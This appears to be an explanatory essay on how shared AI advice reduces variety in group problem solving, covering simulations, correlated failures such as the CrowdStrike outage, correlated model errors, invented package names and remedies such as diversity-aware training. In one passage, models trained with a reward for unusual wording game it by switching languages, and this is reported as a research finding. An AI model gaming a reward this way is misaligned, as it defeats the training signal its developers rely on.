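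Variety helps a group's search only until the group has enough evidence to choose. Researchers call this temporary variety transient diversity. The review *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many apparently unrelated things help teams by maintaining it, including sparse networks, errors in passing on ideas and people's reluctance to change their habits.

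A shared AI advisor could remove the protection that a sparse network offers. Heydari (2026) notes in *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* that people who never talk to each other may still search in the same places if they all consult the same source.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran Zollman's simulations with a wider range of settings and found that isolation helps only when learning is hard. Zollman had set the success rates of the two options at 50% and 50.1%. With groups of ten, the ring's advantage shrank to less than two percentage points when the better option succeeded 51% of the time, and vanished at 52.5%. It also shrank when groups were larger or collected more data per round. With 100 researchers and the original success rates, fully connected groups were right 99.12% of the time and rings 100%, but the rings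 took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the connected groups.

Telling a 50.1% success rate from a known rate of 50% with the usual statistical confidence takes about a million trials, but telling 52.5% from 50% takes only about 1,500. In Zollman's setting, a group that picks the wrong option loses one success per thousand attempts. So in this model, isolation helps most when the wrong option is only slightly less likely to succeed on each attempt. That difference could still matter for a drug that millions of people take, but it would hardly matter for a choice between two similar libraries.

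Rosenstock and colleagues also think there are better remedies than withholding data. Researchers can test both options for longer, or demand more evidence before they drop one. In a related model, researchers sometimes deliberately tried the option they thought was worse. When they did this 35% of the time, fully connected groups outperformed rings, although this effect also shrank when the better option was easier to recognize.

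Other models also suggest that difficulty matters. Pöyhönen (*Value of cognitive diversity in science*, 2017) simulated researchers who searched in different ways and found that diversity and learning from others helped only when the problem was hard enough.

### A simulated research community with an AI advisor

Problems can also be hard because choices interact. For example, a cache in a program's own memory works well on one server, but on ten servers it becomes ten separate caches that may hold conflicting data. Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026) simulated AI advice for problems of this kind in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*. An epistemic monoculture is a community in which everyone investigates in much the same way.

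Each of 100 simulated research teams has a strategy made up of 20 yes-or-no choices, so there are about a million possible strategies. A strategy's score is

f(d) = (1/20) × Σ φᵢ(dᵢ; S(dᵢ))

Here φᵢ is the contribution of choice i, which depends on the choice itself (dᵢ) and on a set of other choices, S(dᵢ), which has nine members in the main results. The researchers draw the contributions at random and rescale the scores so that the best strategy gets 1. Because the choices interact, a team can reach a strategy that no single change would improve, even though a very different strategy scores much higher.

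The AI can advise on only ten of the twenty choices, such as how to analyze data. The other ten involve things like working with patients. Fazelpour and colleagues define modularity as the share of dependencies that stay within the same half, counting each choice's dependence on itself. At a modularity of 1, the halves are separate problems. At 0.6, each choice depends on an average of six choices in its own half and four in the other.

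In each round, a team copies another team, asks the AI, or changes one of its own choices at random. In the main results, it has a 10% chance of copying the strategy of the best team it has contact with. A team has the expertise to change only 5, 10 or 15 of the 20 choices by itself. It keeps any change only if its score improves, but the round is used up either way. When a team isn't copying, it asks the AI in 12.5% to 87.5% of rounds, depending on the setting. At the highest rate, teams explore for themselves in only about 11% of all rounds. Fazelpour and colleagues ran each combination of settings 1,000 times and compared the results with those of communities without AI.

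The basic AI gives everyone the same advice. It recommends the ten computational choices of the best-scoring team in the community, without considering the user's other ten choices. This reduced variety by 25% on average, measured by how many choices two teams differed on during the search.

On problems with a modularity of 0.8 or more, the AI raised the final average score, especially with low to moderate use. On problems at 0.7 or less, it made little difference at best, and heavy use lowered the score. Variety fell most at high modularity, where the AI helped most. A fall in variety is therefore a poor measure of harm, so the narrower range of topics that Hao and colleagues found in AI research doesn't by itself show harm.

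Fazelpour and colleagues identify two ways the AI did harm. Teams sometimes converged on an early leader's choices before anyone had found something better. And when the two halves were closely linked, the leader's choices often didn't suit other teams, which rejected the advice but lost a round they could have used to explore.

Teams with little expertise gained the most from the AI. Those that could change only five choices themselves kept a small advantage to the end. Among teams that could change 15, the AI also raised scores in the first tenth of the rounds, but these early gains often turned into losses. A short trial of an AI advisor could therefore show a benefit that later disappears.

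### Randomized and personalized advice

Fazelpour and colleagues tested two other designs. The randomized AI picks a random team from the top 10% and recommends that team's ten computational choices. The personalized AI finds the single change, among the ten choices it covers, that would most improve the user's own strategy.

| AI design | When the two halves are separate | When the two halves are closely linked |
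|---|---|---|
| Same advice for everyone | Helps, mainly with low to moderate use | Little help at best, harmful with heavy use |
| Randomized | Helps even with heavy use | Little help at best, harmful with heavy use |
| Personalized | Helps slightly less than the randomized design | Helps substantially |

Randomizing kept teams from all copying the same leader, but it didn't make the advice fit each team. The personalized AI avoided that problem and, at low use rates, kept variety at or slightly above its level without AI.

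The personalized AI helped less when the halves were fully separate, possibly because it always recommended the best immediate step, which led teams to the nearest good strategy instead of a better one farther away. A version that could recommend two changes at once did better. Teams also gained more when they focused their own exploration on the choices the AI didn't cover.

Personalized advice differs from basic advice in several ways, so Fazelpour and colleagues ran another test to find out which difference mattered. They used an AI that copied all ten computational choices from another team, as the basic AI did, but picked the team whose choices would work best with the user's other ten. It did much better than the basic AI, so fit with the user's situation accounts for much of the advantage of personalized advice.

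These results depend on an AI that has far more information than a real one. The personalized AI has access to the user's whole strategy and the true scores of changes the user hasn't tried, which gives the user the benefit of ten experiments without having to run them. Fazelpour and colleagues also tested a version that sometimes recommended a random change, and it did only slightly worse. But random errors don't capture how real advice can be wrong in the same way for many users.

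The basic AI recommends whatever works best in the community at that moment, while a chatbot tends to recommend what was common in its training data. A chatbot may therefore be slower to spread a new discovery, and may keep recommending an old approach after the best teams have stopped using it.

### When shared advice helps the group

In the 20-team example, giving every team the same advice harms the search in the first round, when the teams should try different experiments. It is ideal in the second round, because all 20 teams should then switch to the best approach found.

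Heydari expresses this trade-off as a comparison. Let g be the immediate benefit of giving everyone the same advice, Δρ the resulting increase in how much their searches overlap, and ν the future value of keeping the searches independent. If other effects are small, varied advice is better when

ν × Δρ > g

When the evidence already favors one answer, ν is close to zero and common advice works better than varied advice. Heydari warns that researchers must estimate ν separately, not infer it from a case in which variety happened to work well.

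Shared advice therefore seems most useful when users know little about the problem, the same solution works in many settings, and a bad choice is easy to notice and reverse. Adding a standard payment service to an ordinary web shop often meets these conditions. A company's choice of products and customers usually doesn't, because it depends on the company's staff, costs and competitors. Many technical choices fall in between, and how well they work in other settings depends partly on how a team builds its software. Putting a cache behind a small interface, as Fable 5 sometimes did, makes the problem more modular.

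### What researchers could measure

Simulations can show that a mechanism is possible and which conditions it needs, but not how often real groups meet those conditions. Rosenstock and colleagues point out that nobody knows which real communities correspond to which model. In the simulation by Fazelpour and colleagues, teams judge every suggestion instantly and correctly, so they lose only one round to bad advice. The model leaves out competition for credit or customers and failures that affect many users at once.

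Researchers could measure some of the conditions directly. To measure how hard the problem is, they could estimate how many trials it takes to tell which of two competing tools is better. To find out how much choices interact, they could swap one component between several working systems and check whether the best component is the same in each. If it is, uniform advice about that component should carry over well.

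The harm also depends on how fast results spread, including failures. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) analyzed 24,008 runs by AI agents on 228 tasks. Runs that didn't reach the task's reference score accounted for 90.2% of the total cost of $63,483. These runs can still be useful because they rule out approaches, but only if later agents learn about them. Otherwise each new agent may pay to try the same failed approaches.

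Sharing failures can also be risky. *Scaling Science* (2026) describes how a low score from an unreliable computer simulation could be recorded as a failure, and AI systems that read the record could then keep avoiding that candidate. Zollman's four researchers made much the same mistake. Recording the strength of the evidence would make it easier to decide which failed candidates to test again.

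The third condition is whether AI makes new approaches cheaper to try. *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026), a review, cites a study of nine startups in which generative AI lowered the cost of experiments and let the companies run several at once. In the 20-team example, if AI lets a team test a new approach alongside its normal work for 0.4, instead of giving up 2.2, the first team to explore gains, because the chance of a better second round is worth 0.5 to it. Further attempts are worth less to the teams that make them, because another team may succeed anyway, so once three teams are exploring, the rest prefer to wait. Average pay rises from 10 to 11.3 if those three teams test different approaches, but only to 10.4 if they all test the same suggestion.

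AI may reduce the effort of testing ideas much more for software than for chemistry or medicine. *Scaling Science* notes that testing a proposal in a physical experiment usually takes much longer than generating it. Making tests easier to run also doesn't guarantee that anyone will use them to explore. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents ran real experiments using hundreds of hours of computing time, but committed to unpromising approaches too quickly. The researchers had seen this in pilot runs and told the agents to explore for at least 48 hours before writing a paper, although a second AI could end that period early if it judged that they had explored enough.

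## Reliability gains and failures that strike many users at once

A team that picks a widely used library benefits from its other users. Suppose each user has a 1% chance per month of finding and reporting a rare bug. With 10 users, the maintainers have about a 10% chance of hearing about the bug in any month. With 1,000 users, they will almost certainly hear about it in the first month, and one fix then serves everyone. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar benefit in AI research, where improving a shared model improves many of the systems built on it. Common tools also make it easier to hire people, share documentation and get working code from AI.

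The weakest users may gain the most, because a standard answer is often better than their own. In the story experiment, AI ideas most helped the writers who had done badly on a creativity test. But in Kenya, struggling business owners did worse with an AI mentor, so sensible general advice doesn't always help the people who need it most.

A correlated failure affects many users at once because they rely on the same thing, such as a shared tool.

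### One hundred organizations

Suppose 100 organizations each use a different approach, and each approach has an independent 2% chance of failing in a given year. On average, two organizations fail per year. If all 100 switch to one better-tested approach with a 1% chance of failing, the average falls to one per year. But the organizations now fail together, so on average all 100 fail in one year per century and none fail in the other 99.

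The switch halves the expected damage if damage grows in proportion to the number of failures, but greatly increases it if damage grows with the square of that number. With separate approaches, the expected square is the variance plus the square of the mean, or 100 × 0.02 × 0.98 + 2² = 5.96, compared with 0.01 × 100² = 100 for the shared approach. The shared approach would need a failure rate of about 0.06% to match the separate ones on this measure.

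| Arrangement | Expected failures per year | Chance that all 100 fail | Expected damage (squared) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 approaches, 2% risk each | 2 | Practically zero | 6 |
| 5 approaches with 20 users each, 1% risk | 1 | 1 in 10 billion | 21 |
| 2 approaches with 50 users each, 1% risk | 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 51 |
| 1 approach, 1% risk | 1 | 1 in 100 | 100 |

If two approaches rarely fail in the same year, the expected damage is roughly the failure rate times 100², divided by the effective number of approaches. Going from one approach to two therefore cuts the expected damage by about half.

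Damage can grow faster than the number of failures when organizations depend on each other in an emergency. If one hospital's computers fail, ambulances can take patients elsewhere, but not if every hospital in the region has the same problem. Damage stays closer to proportional when the failures don't affect each other, as when 100 companies can't send out their internal newsletters. It can also grow more slowly, because one diagnosis and repair may work for everyone. If damage grows as some power of the number of failures, the two extremes in the table do equally well at a power of about 1.2, so even a modest tendency for failures to make each other worse favors separate approaches.

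This advantage depends heavily on separate approaches failing independently. If the correlation between any two organizations' failures is 0.1, the expected damage with 100 approaches rises from 6 to 25. At a correlation of just under 0.5, the expected damage reaches 100, and the separate approaches are no safer than the shared one.

### Software monocultures and the CrowdStrike outage

Security researchers were debating this trade-off long before AI advisors existed. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) warned in *CyberInsecurity* that Microsoft's dominance put computer security at risk. According to Ward (2003), in *Microsoft Monopoly Puts Computing at Risk*, they wrote that "the goal must be to break the monoculture." They compared the risk to that in farming, where a single disease can wipe out a uniform crop. EDRi, a European digital rights group, reports that they called for government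 intervention. Geer (2003) added in a follow-up article, *Monopoly Considered Harmful*, that monocultures in farming need ever more energy and fertilizer.

The comparison with farming has limits, because a software company can copy a fix to millions of computers at almost no cost, while a farmer can't make a field of wheat resistant to a disease overnight. But attackers look for weaknesses in popular software because one weakness gives them many victims. A shared approach may therefore fail more often as more people adopt it, even though more users help find its bugs.

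The best-known recent case began on July 19, 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent out a configuration update for its Windows program and the computers that received it began to crash. The failure involved neither an attack nor AI advice, and CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) describes the update as a regular one. The Hacker News (2024) reports that the most prominent of several causes was a mismatch in the inputs passed within the program. Computers running Linux or macOS don't use the faulty file and kept working, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details on Today's Outage*. By July 29, about 99% of the Windows installations were back online.

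The crash affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines (Doan and Day, 2024, *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1%*). Microsoft said the disruption was wide because many CrowdStrike customers run critical services, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike update snafu affected 8.5 million Windows devices*. An effective number calculated over all Windows computers would not have revealed this risk, because a product with a 1% share barely changes it. To find such risks, researchers would have to measure shares separately for hospitals, airlines and banks.

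The CrowdStrike outage hit many customers at once because they used the same software and received the faulty update at nearly the same time. AI advice can lead a thousand teams to the same library, but they may run different versions and update them in different months. A hosted service such as Stripe is closer to the CrowdStrike case, since an outage there can stop payments for all its customers at once. When an agent writes custom code for each user, no common update can break all of it, but each owner has to find and fix mistakes separately.

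### Separately written programs with the same mistakes

Custom code protects a group from correlated failures only if different programs contain different mistakes. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether they do. Some engineers had proposed making critical systems safer by having several teams write the same program and letting the versions vote on each answer. This works best if the versions fail independently.

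Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each separately write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 tests. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using five coding agents, 23 models and three programming languages. Of their 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. Both teams then ran every program on a million more tests.

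| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Tests on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if failures were independent | About 126 | 115 |

The table doesn't show that agents make more varied mistakes than people do. The agents' programs seem less correlated than the students', but one very poor program accounts for much of the 115 expected joint failures. When Ron and colleagues looked at each programming language separately, joint failures were 17 to 155 times as common as independence would predict.

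Some of the students' shared mistakes were subtle. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives the same result in exact arithmetic but not with the limited precision used in the task. Many of the agents' programs computed the circle through three points when they needed the smallest circle containing them. The circle through the points is far too large when they form a long, flat triangle. This circle mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several companies' agents, although none of the programs written with OpenAI's Codex failed.

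Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone. They also suggest that ordinary testing catches individual slips more easily than common misconceptions, so the mistakes that survive are more likely to be shared. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor differences in how programmers work would do little to prevent shared mistakes.

Voting still reduced failures. When Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs, the average number of failures per million tests fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group failed 419 times. Voting corrects a mistake that only one program in the group makes, but if two make the same mistake, they outvote the program that is right.

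*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller benefit on 224 programming problems. Letting five programs vote raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30% of that possible gain. Using several models therefore makes programs fail less often in the same places, but their failures are still far from independent.

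### How often different models make the same error

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined only multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because agreement on correct answers is harmless. In a set of 71 models, the two gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random picks among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. In a larger set of 349 models, the two matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

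Random picking is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are much more tempting than others. People would probably choose the same ones fairly often too, but the study has no human comparison group. The official answers can also be wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models gave the same supposedly wrong answer. In six of them, the official answer was wrong or more than one option was correct.

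*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. If three forecasters are equally good, averaging their forecasts reduces the variance of the error by 53% at a correlation of 0.2 but by only 15% at 0.77, so someone who consults all three models would gain little over consulting one.

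Part of this correlation may be unavoidable, because an event that nobody could have predicted pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction. The human range also comes from earlier research, whose questions may have been easier or harder to predict. Still, the gap is large, and the result fits the creativity tests in which models from different companies gave similar answers.

### When more accurate advice makes a group worse off

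A shared advisor can lower a group's results even if nothing breaks down. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows this for two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked remaining candidate on its list.

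A made-up example shows how sharing a more accurate algorithm can go wrong. Two firms each hire one of three candidates, who are worth 10, 6 and 0 to a firm. A correct ranking lists them in that order, and a wrong one lists them as 6, 0, 10. The algorithm is right 94% of the time, while each firm's own ranking is right 80% of the time, independently of the other's. If both firms use the algorithm, they miss the best candidate whenever it is wrong, which is 6% of the time. If they use their own rankings, they miss the best candidate only when both are wrong, which is 4% of the time.

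| | Other firm uses its own ranking | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses its own ranking | 7.80 | 7.66 |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 8.22 | 7.70 |

The table shows the average value of the person a firm hires. Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. Yet when both use it, they average 7.70, compared with 7.80 if both relied on their own judgment. Neither firm would see a sudden failure that revealed the problem.

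The loss here is about 1%, and Kleinberg and Raghavan calculate a loss of about 4% in one of their own examples. In another, with three firms and four candidates, the average falls only from 0.552 to 0.551. The effect depends on the kind of mistakes in the rankings, and under some assumptions it disappears or reverses. For a related hiring model, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) establishes an upper limit on the loss and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

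Kim and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated job market with real resumes and 20 language models. Among the markets that used models, firms hired the least suitable people when they all relied on the same randomly chosen model. Firms did best when each used a recent model from a different AI company, although these models' errors were more correlated than those of randomly chosen models. The recent models' accuracy evidently mattered more than the loss of variety.

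This mechanism requires competition for something scarce. It could apply to companies that ask an AI which market to enter or whom to hire, but not to a choice of database, because one company's use of PostgreSQL doesn't prevent others from using it.

### People whom every system fails

Averages can also hide a small group of people who get bad results everywhere. Suppose three companies screen job applicants, and each wrongly rejects 10% of the qualified ones. If their mistakes are independent, all three reject only 0.1% of qualified applicants. If they use the same system, all three reject the same 10%. Bommasani and colleagues measure this effect as the share of people whom every system fails, divided by the share expected if the failures were independent. Here, sharing a system raises the ratio from 1 to 100, while each company's accuracy stays the same.

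They found that systems trained on exactly the same data usually failed the same people more often than systems trained on different samples of similar data. Building systems on the same large model had mixed effects. For some image tasks, their failures overlapped less than those of systems trained from scratch. Failures were also more concentrated on individuals than on racial groups, so checking for differences between groups could miss them.

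In another of Kim and colleagues' simulations, 20 firms with the same job description each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had picked people at random, the figure would have been 0.3%. Some of the rejected applicants were presumably unsuitable, so the 20% figure doesn't measure unfair rejections. In the simulated job market, applicants who were hired got jobs they liked better when all firms used the same model, because more firms wanted the same people.

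Users of AI advice with unusual needs could face a similar problem. A merchant in a country that Stripe doesn't serve may ask a second assistant for another payment service and get Stripe again. The large majority for whom Stripe works would have no reason to notice.

### Invented package names

Language models sometimes recommend a software package that doesn't exist. Usually the installation fails. But if many users get the same invented name, an attacker can publish harmful code under that name and wait for someone to install it. The best-known study, by Spracklen and colleagues (2025), tested 16 models. According to *PackMonitor* (2026), 19.7% of the packages those models recommended were invented, with 205,474 distinct names.

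Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated the test with five newer models from four companies. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned didn't exist, about the same rate as for the commercial models in the earlier study. The five models had 104 invented names in common. These are 5% of the 2,282 distinct invented names, but Churilov's counts imply that they make up 42% of all mentions of invented packages.

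This may partly explain why *WildCode Revisited* (2025) reaches a more reassuring conclusion. It reports that newer models' invented names tend to be one-offs rather than shared by many models. That can be true of most names even if a few shared ones account for a large part of the risk. The two studies also used different requests, and *WildCode Revisited* tested newer models only on requests that had previously led to insecure code.

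Only 25 of these 2,282 names had become real packages within about six months, and at least one of those packages was malicious. Churilov also found that the models suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malicious packages before the test, which the registries had since removed. The test didn't include agents that look up packages before recommending them, and these may make fewer such mistakes.

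Neither the invented package names nor the CrowdStrike outage is an example of a large failure caused by shared AI advice. Churilov didn't measure whether anyone installed the malicious package because an AI had suggested it, and CrowdStrike's customers received a faulty update from a company they had chosen themselves. Such a failure could also be hard to recognize, because investigators can usually find out which software failed but would also need to know why each organization had chosen it.

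## Ways to keep variety and how well they work

The simplest way to get more varied answers from a language model is to raise its temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses each word. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) tried this with models that were given real people's backgrounds, such as their age, education and first language, and asked for metaphors about experiences like sitting through a boring class. GPT-4o mini's metaphors were most varied at a temperature of 2.0, but about one word in seven was gibberish.

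Random variation like this can raise a diversity score without giving anyone a better option. A useful alternative has to recommend something different that also works, so *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) warns against judging diversity apart from quality. A remedy can also give each user several good options without increasing variety across users, if everyone gets the same options and picks the same one.

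### Training models to give different good answers

If training rewards only quality, a model can do well by giving its best-rated answer every time. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, changed the reward. In their method, called DARLING, the model answers each request eight times, and a second model groups the answers that mean the same thing. An answer's diversity is the share of the other answers that differ from it in meaning, and

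reward = quality × diversity

Suppose a model writes four jokes about programming, and two of them make the same pun on "bug". Each bug joke differs from two of the other three jokes, so its diversity is 2/3, while the other two jokes each have a diversity of 1. If the bug jokes have a quality of 9 and another joke has a quality of 7, multiplying quality by diversity gives rewards of 6 and 7, so training favors the less common joke. If that joke's quality were only 5, training would favor the bug jokes.

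The table shows results for two sizes of Meta's Llama model. The win rate is how often GPT-4o, as judge, picked the model's answer over a reference answer.

| Training | Distinct answers, small model | Win rate, small model | Distinct answers, large model | Win rate, large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 5.28 | 31.9% | 2.95 | 44.6% |
| Reward for quality only | 2.08 | 48.7% | 2.31 | 73.3% |
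| DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% | 4.26 | 80.4% |

For the small model, DARLING mostly prevented a loss of variety. Its win rate on one set of hard requests was slightly lower than the quality-only reward's (31.1% compared with 33.9%), but the margins of error overlap.

Competition mathematics gives stronger evidence that the extra variety was useful, because a program can check the answers. With DARLING, a small Qwen model solved 26.9% of problems on the first try, up from 23.4% with the quality-only reward. Given 128 tries, it solved 61.0%, up from 53.4%. But when Li and colleagues rewarded unusual word sequences instead of different meanings, the model often earned the reward by switching languages or commenting on how hard the problem was, and its first-try score fell to 22.5%.

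In one example, Li and colleagues asked the large Llama model four times which store to check first for a leather wallet, and it named Amazon every time. After training with DARLING, it named Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice. Li and colleagues consider the two Bellroy answers meaningfully different because they give different reasons, but a competing shop would count them as the same advice.

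Newer methods aim to produce variety on request. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains a model with markers that each call up a different kind of answer, and *PRISM* (2026) has a similar aim. Such methods could let users keep conventional answers for routine work and ask for unusual ones for other tasks.

### Asking for several answers

Users can get more varied answers by changing how they ask. In verbalized sampling, which Zhang and colleagues used to get the rarer US states, the user asks the model for about five answers and the probability of each. The user can also ask only for answers with a probability below 10%. In creative writing, the method produced answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as ordinary requests did.

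| Task | One answer per request | Five answers per request | Five answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking for five jokes produced almost all of the gain in variety. The basic version of verbalized sampling lowered quality somewhat, though less in larger models. Asking larger models to reason before listing their answers improved quality. On questions with many correct answers, nearly all the answers were still correct.

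These tests count every answer on the list, but a user who needs a database will normally choose one. If everyone gets the same five suggestions, and 80% take the first while the rest split evenly among the other four, the effective number of approaches is 1.5.

Asking for a list still seems worthwhile for software, because coding models can name languages they rarely use by default. A programmer can ask for several options and the case for each before letting an agent install anything.

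The right kind of variety also depends on the task. Liu Xia describes work by researchers at Meta and MIT in which the model first identifies the type of task and then selects a suitable prompt. For an algebra problem, the prompt asks for several ways to solve it, which adds variety without adding wrong answers.

### Different personas and different models

In Doshi and Hauser's story experiment, every AI idea on a given topic came from the same request. In *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, Wan and Kalman instead created ten AI personas with different backgrounds and interests, such as Carlos from the Caribbean, who likes comedy and technology. Each persona wrote 30 plots, and writers who asked for ideas got random picks from the resulting 300. On a scale where 100 means identical, plots from different personas had an average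 similarity of 82.9, compared with 91.0 for plots from the original request.

The 97 stories that people then wrote were no more alike with AI ideas than without them. A story's average similarity to its group was 90.6 without AI, 90.1 with access to one AI plot and 90.2 with access to up to five. The experiment was small and had only a 55% chance of detecting differences as large as those found. But the margin of error for the one-plot group ranges from a fall of about 1.5 points to a rise of about 0.5, which excludes the rise of 0.87 that Doshi and Hauser found. The personas therefore probably prevented at least some of the convergence. Wan and Kalman didn't test whether the AI ideas still made the stories better, so any loss of quality is unknown.

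This approach depends on someone assigning different personas. If programmers chose their own, a thousand of them might all tell the AI to act as an experienced software engineer.

Personas were a poor substitute for people in Dong and Yakura's simulation, where even the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached only 75.3% of the diversity of people working without AI. Diversity was higher when models given personas of non-native English speakers wrote in those speakers' native languages and then translated the result. Similarly, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, got more varied answers by combining samples in which a model reasoned in different languages.

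Dong and Yakura also conclude that spreading users across AI companies doesn't restore the lost variety. They cite Jiang and colleagues, who got similar answers from different companies' models, and point out that all three model families in their own simulation were less varied than every human group. This evidence supports their conclusion for open-ended writing, but they report results for each family separately, not for a mixture of the three. In software, a second company's agent can add some variety, as Codex did to Claude Code's choice of JavaScript tools.

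Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, tested whether one user can benefit from several models. They collected 50 answers per request from each of 18 models, added up the quality scores of the distinct answers, and divided by the highest possible total. Using the single best model for every request scored 23.8%, while picking a model at random for each request scored 18.1%. A program trained to choose the model scored 26.3%, and choosing the best model for each request would have scored 33.0%.

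The highest-scoring single model was one of the smallest. It gave 42.6 distinct answers out of 50, but their average quality was 3.0, compared with 3.7 for randomly picked models. So even a score that includes quality can be higher for many mediocre answers than for fewer good ones.

### Showing users what is common

People may not realize that an AI's suggestion is one that everybody gets. For *Seeing the Hivemind*, Khan and Wester built a tool that collects 12 answers to a user's request and displays them on a map, with a yellow zone where they cluster. A slider moves the next answer away from that zone. The tool does this by avoiding words that a smaller, weaker model would also choose and by penalizing phrases that recur in the 12 answers.

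At the strong setting, answers were 85% farther from the consensus for creative tasks, 119% farther for brainstorming and 167% farther for technical explanations. The technical answers had started very close together, so their absolute change was the smallest. In a related test at the same setting, relevance to the request fell by 14%, and the text became almost ten times less predictable to the model.

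Less predictable text can still be easy to read. Sixteen participants rated answers from the strong setting as more coherent than ordinary ones (3.92 against 3.48 out of 5) and more useful (3.60 against 3.10). However, they rated only finished texts, so the study can't show whether the tool would make people's own work more varied. Khan and Wester also acknowledge that their distance measure can't distinguish new ideas from new wording.

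Before hearing an explanation, only four of the 16 participants understood that the map's yellow zone marked common answers, and six thought it marked the best ones. A display like this could push users toward the consensus. Khan and Wester suggest labeling the zone "common" to avoid this. For technical advice, some users may still have good reason to prefer the common answer. They may find it reassuring, for example, that the AI recommends Stripe for nine in ten similar projects.

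### Thinking first and asking AI later

People can also protect their own ideas by writing them down before they consult AI. In *Timing Matters*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people for arguments supporting a health claim. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, and the other half could use it only after writing three ideas of their own. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap with the AI's ideas was 0.65 for those who started alone and 0.90 for the others. Starting alone took 24% longer on average.

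Some of that difference comes from the study's design, because three of the ideas already existed when the AI became available. Qin and colleagues also found no significant difference in how varied each person's ideas were, and they didn't compare ideas between people.

Dong and Yakura did make that comparison, with 644 writers. One group wrote metaphors without AI, one saw five AI-written metaphors first, and one wrote their own metaphors and then got AI help explaining them. The table shows how similar each group's metaphors were to the group's average, so lower numbers mean more variety.

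| Writers | No AI | AI suggested metaphors | AI helped with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native English speakers | 0.421 | 0.457 | 0.426 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.398 | 0.451 | 0.409 |

The metaphors stayed varied when AI helped only with explanations, which is unsurprising because people had written them before the AI did anything. When Dong and Yakura measured the metaphors and explanations together, both AI groups' work was less varied than that of the group without AI, and the two AI groups didn't differ significantly. Having people start without AI kept their central ideas varied, but not everything that came after. Much of what matters in software comes after the central idea, so a founder may think of an original product and still get the usual database, login system and page design.

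Organizations can go further and assign each team a different starting approach. Five teams planning a product could each start with a different group of customers, then ask AI to help develop the plan. Teams that use coding agents can list their chosen tools in the agent's instruction file. Wan and Kalman's experiment is the closest test of this idea among the studies here, because they randomized which plots each writer saw. Dong and Yakura also cite research in which limiting contact between subgroups improved a group's results, as it did in some of Zollman's simulations. The teams still need to compare results eventually.

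### Who would pay for variety

Most of these remedies take the user more time or leave them less certain, while other people get much of the benefit. Dong and Yakura found this conflict in the ratings that 351 people gave the metaphors. AI suggestions raised the scores for aptness and explanation by 3 to 4 points out of 100. An average writer would therefore have reason to use the suggestions, even though they did little for the most original metaphors. When the AI helped only with explanations, non-native speakers got no clear benefit on average.

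In the earlier example of 20 teams, payments could solve the problem. The ten teams that waited earned 2.2 more on average than the ten that explored. If each waiting team paid an explorer 1.1, both groups would earn the same, and more than if nobody had explored. Competing companies would struggle to arrange this, because each would prefer that the others pay. A company that owned all 20 teams wouldn't need the payments, because it would keep everything the teams earned. Agencies that fund research and investors with stakes in many startups are in a similar position, so they are the most likely to pay for variety.

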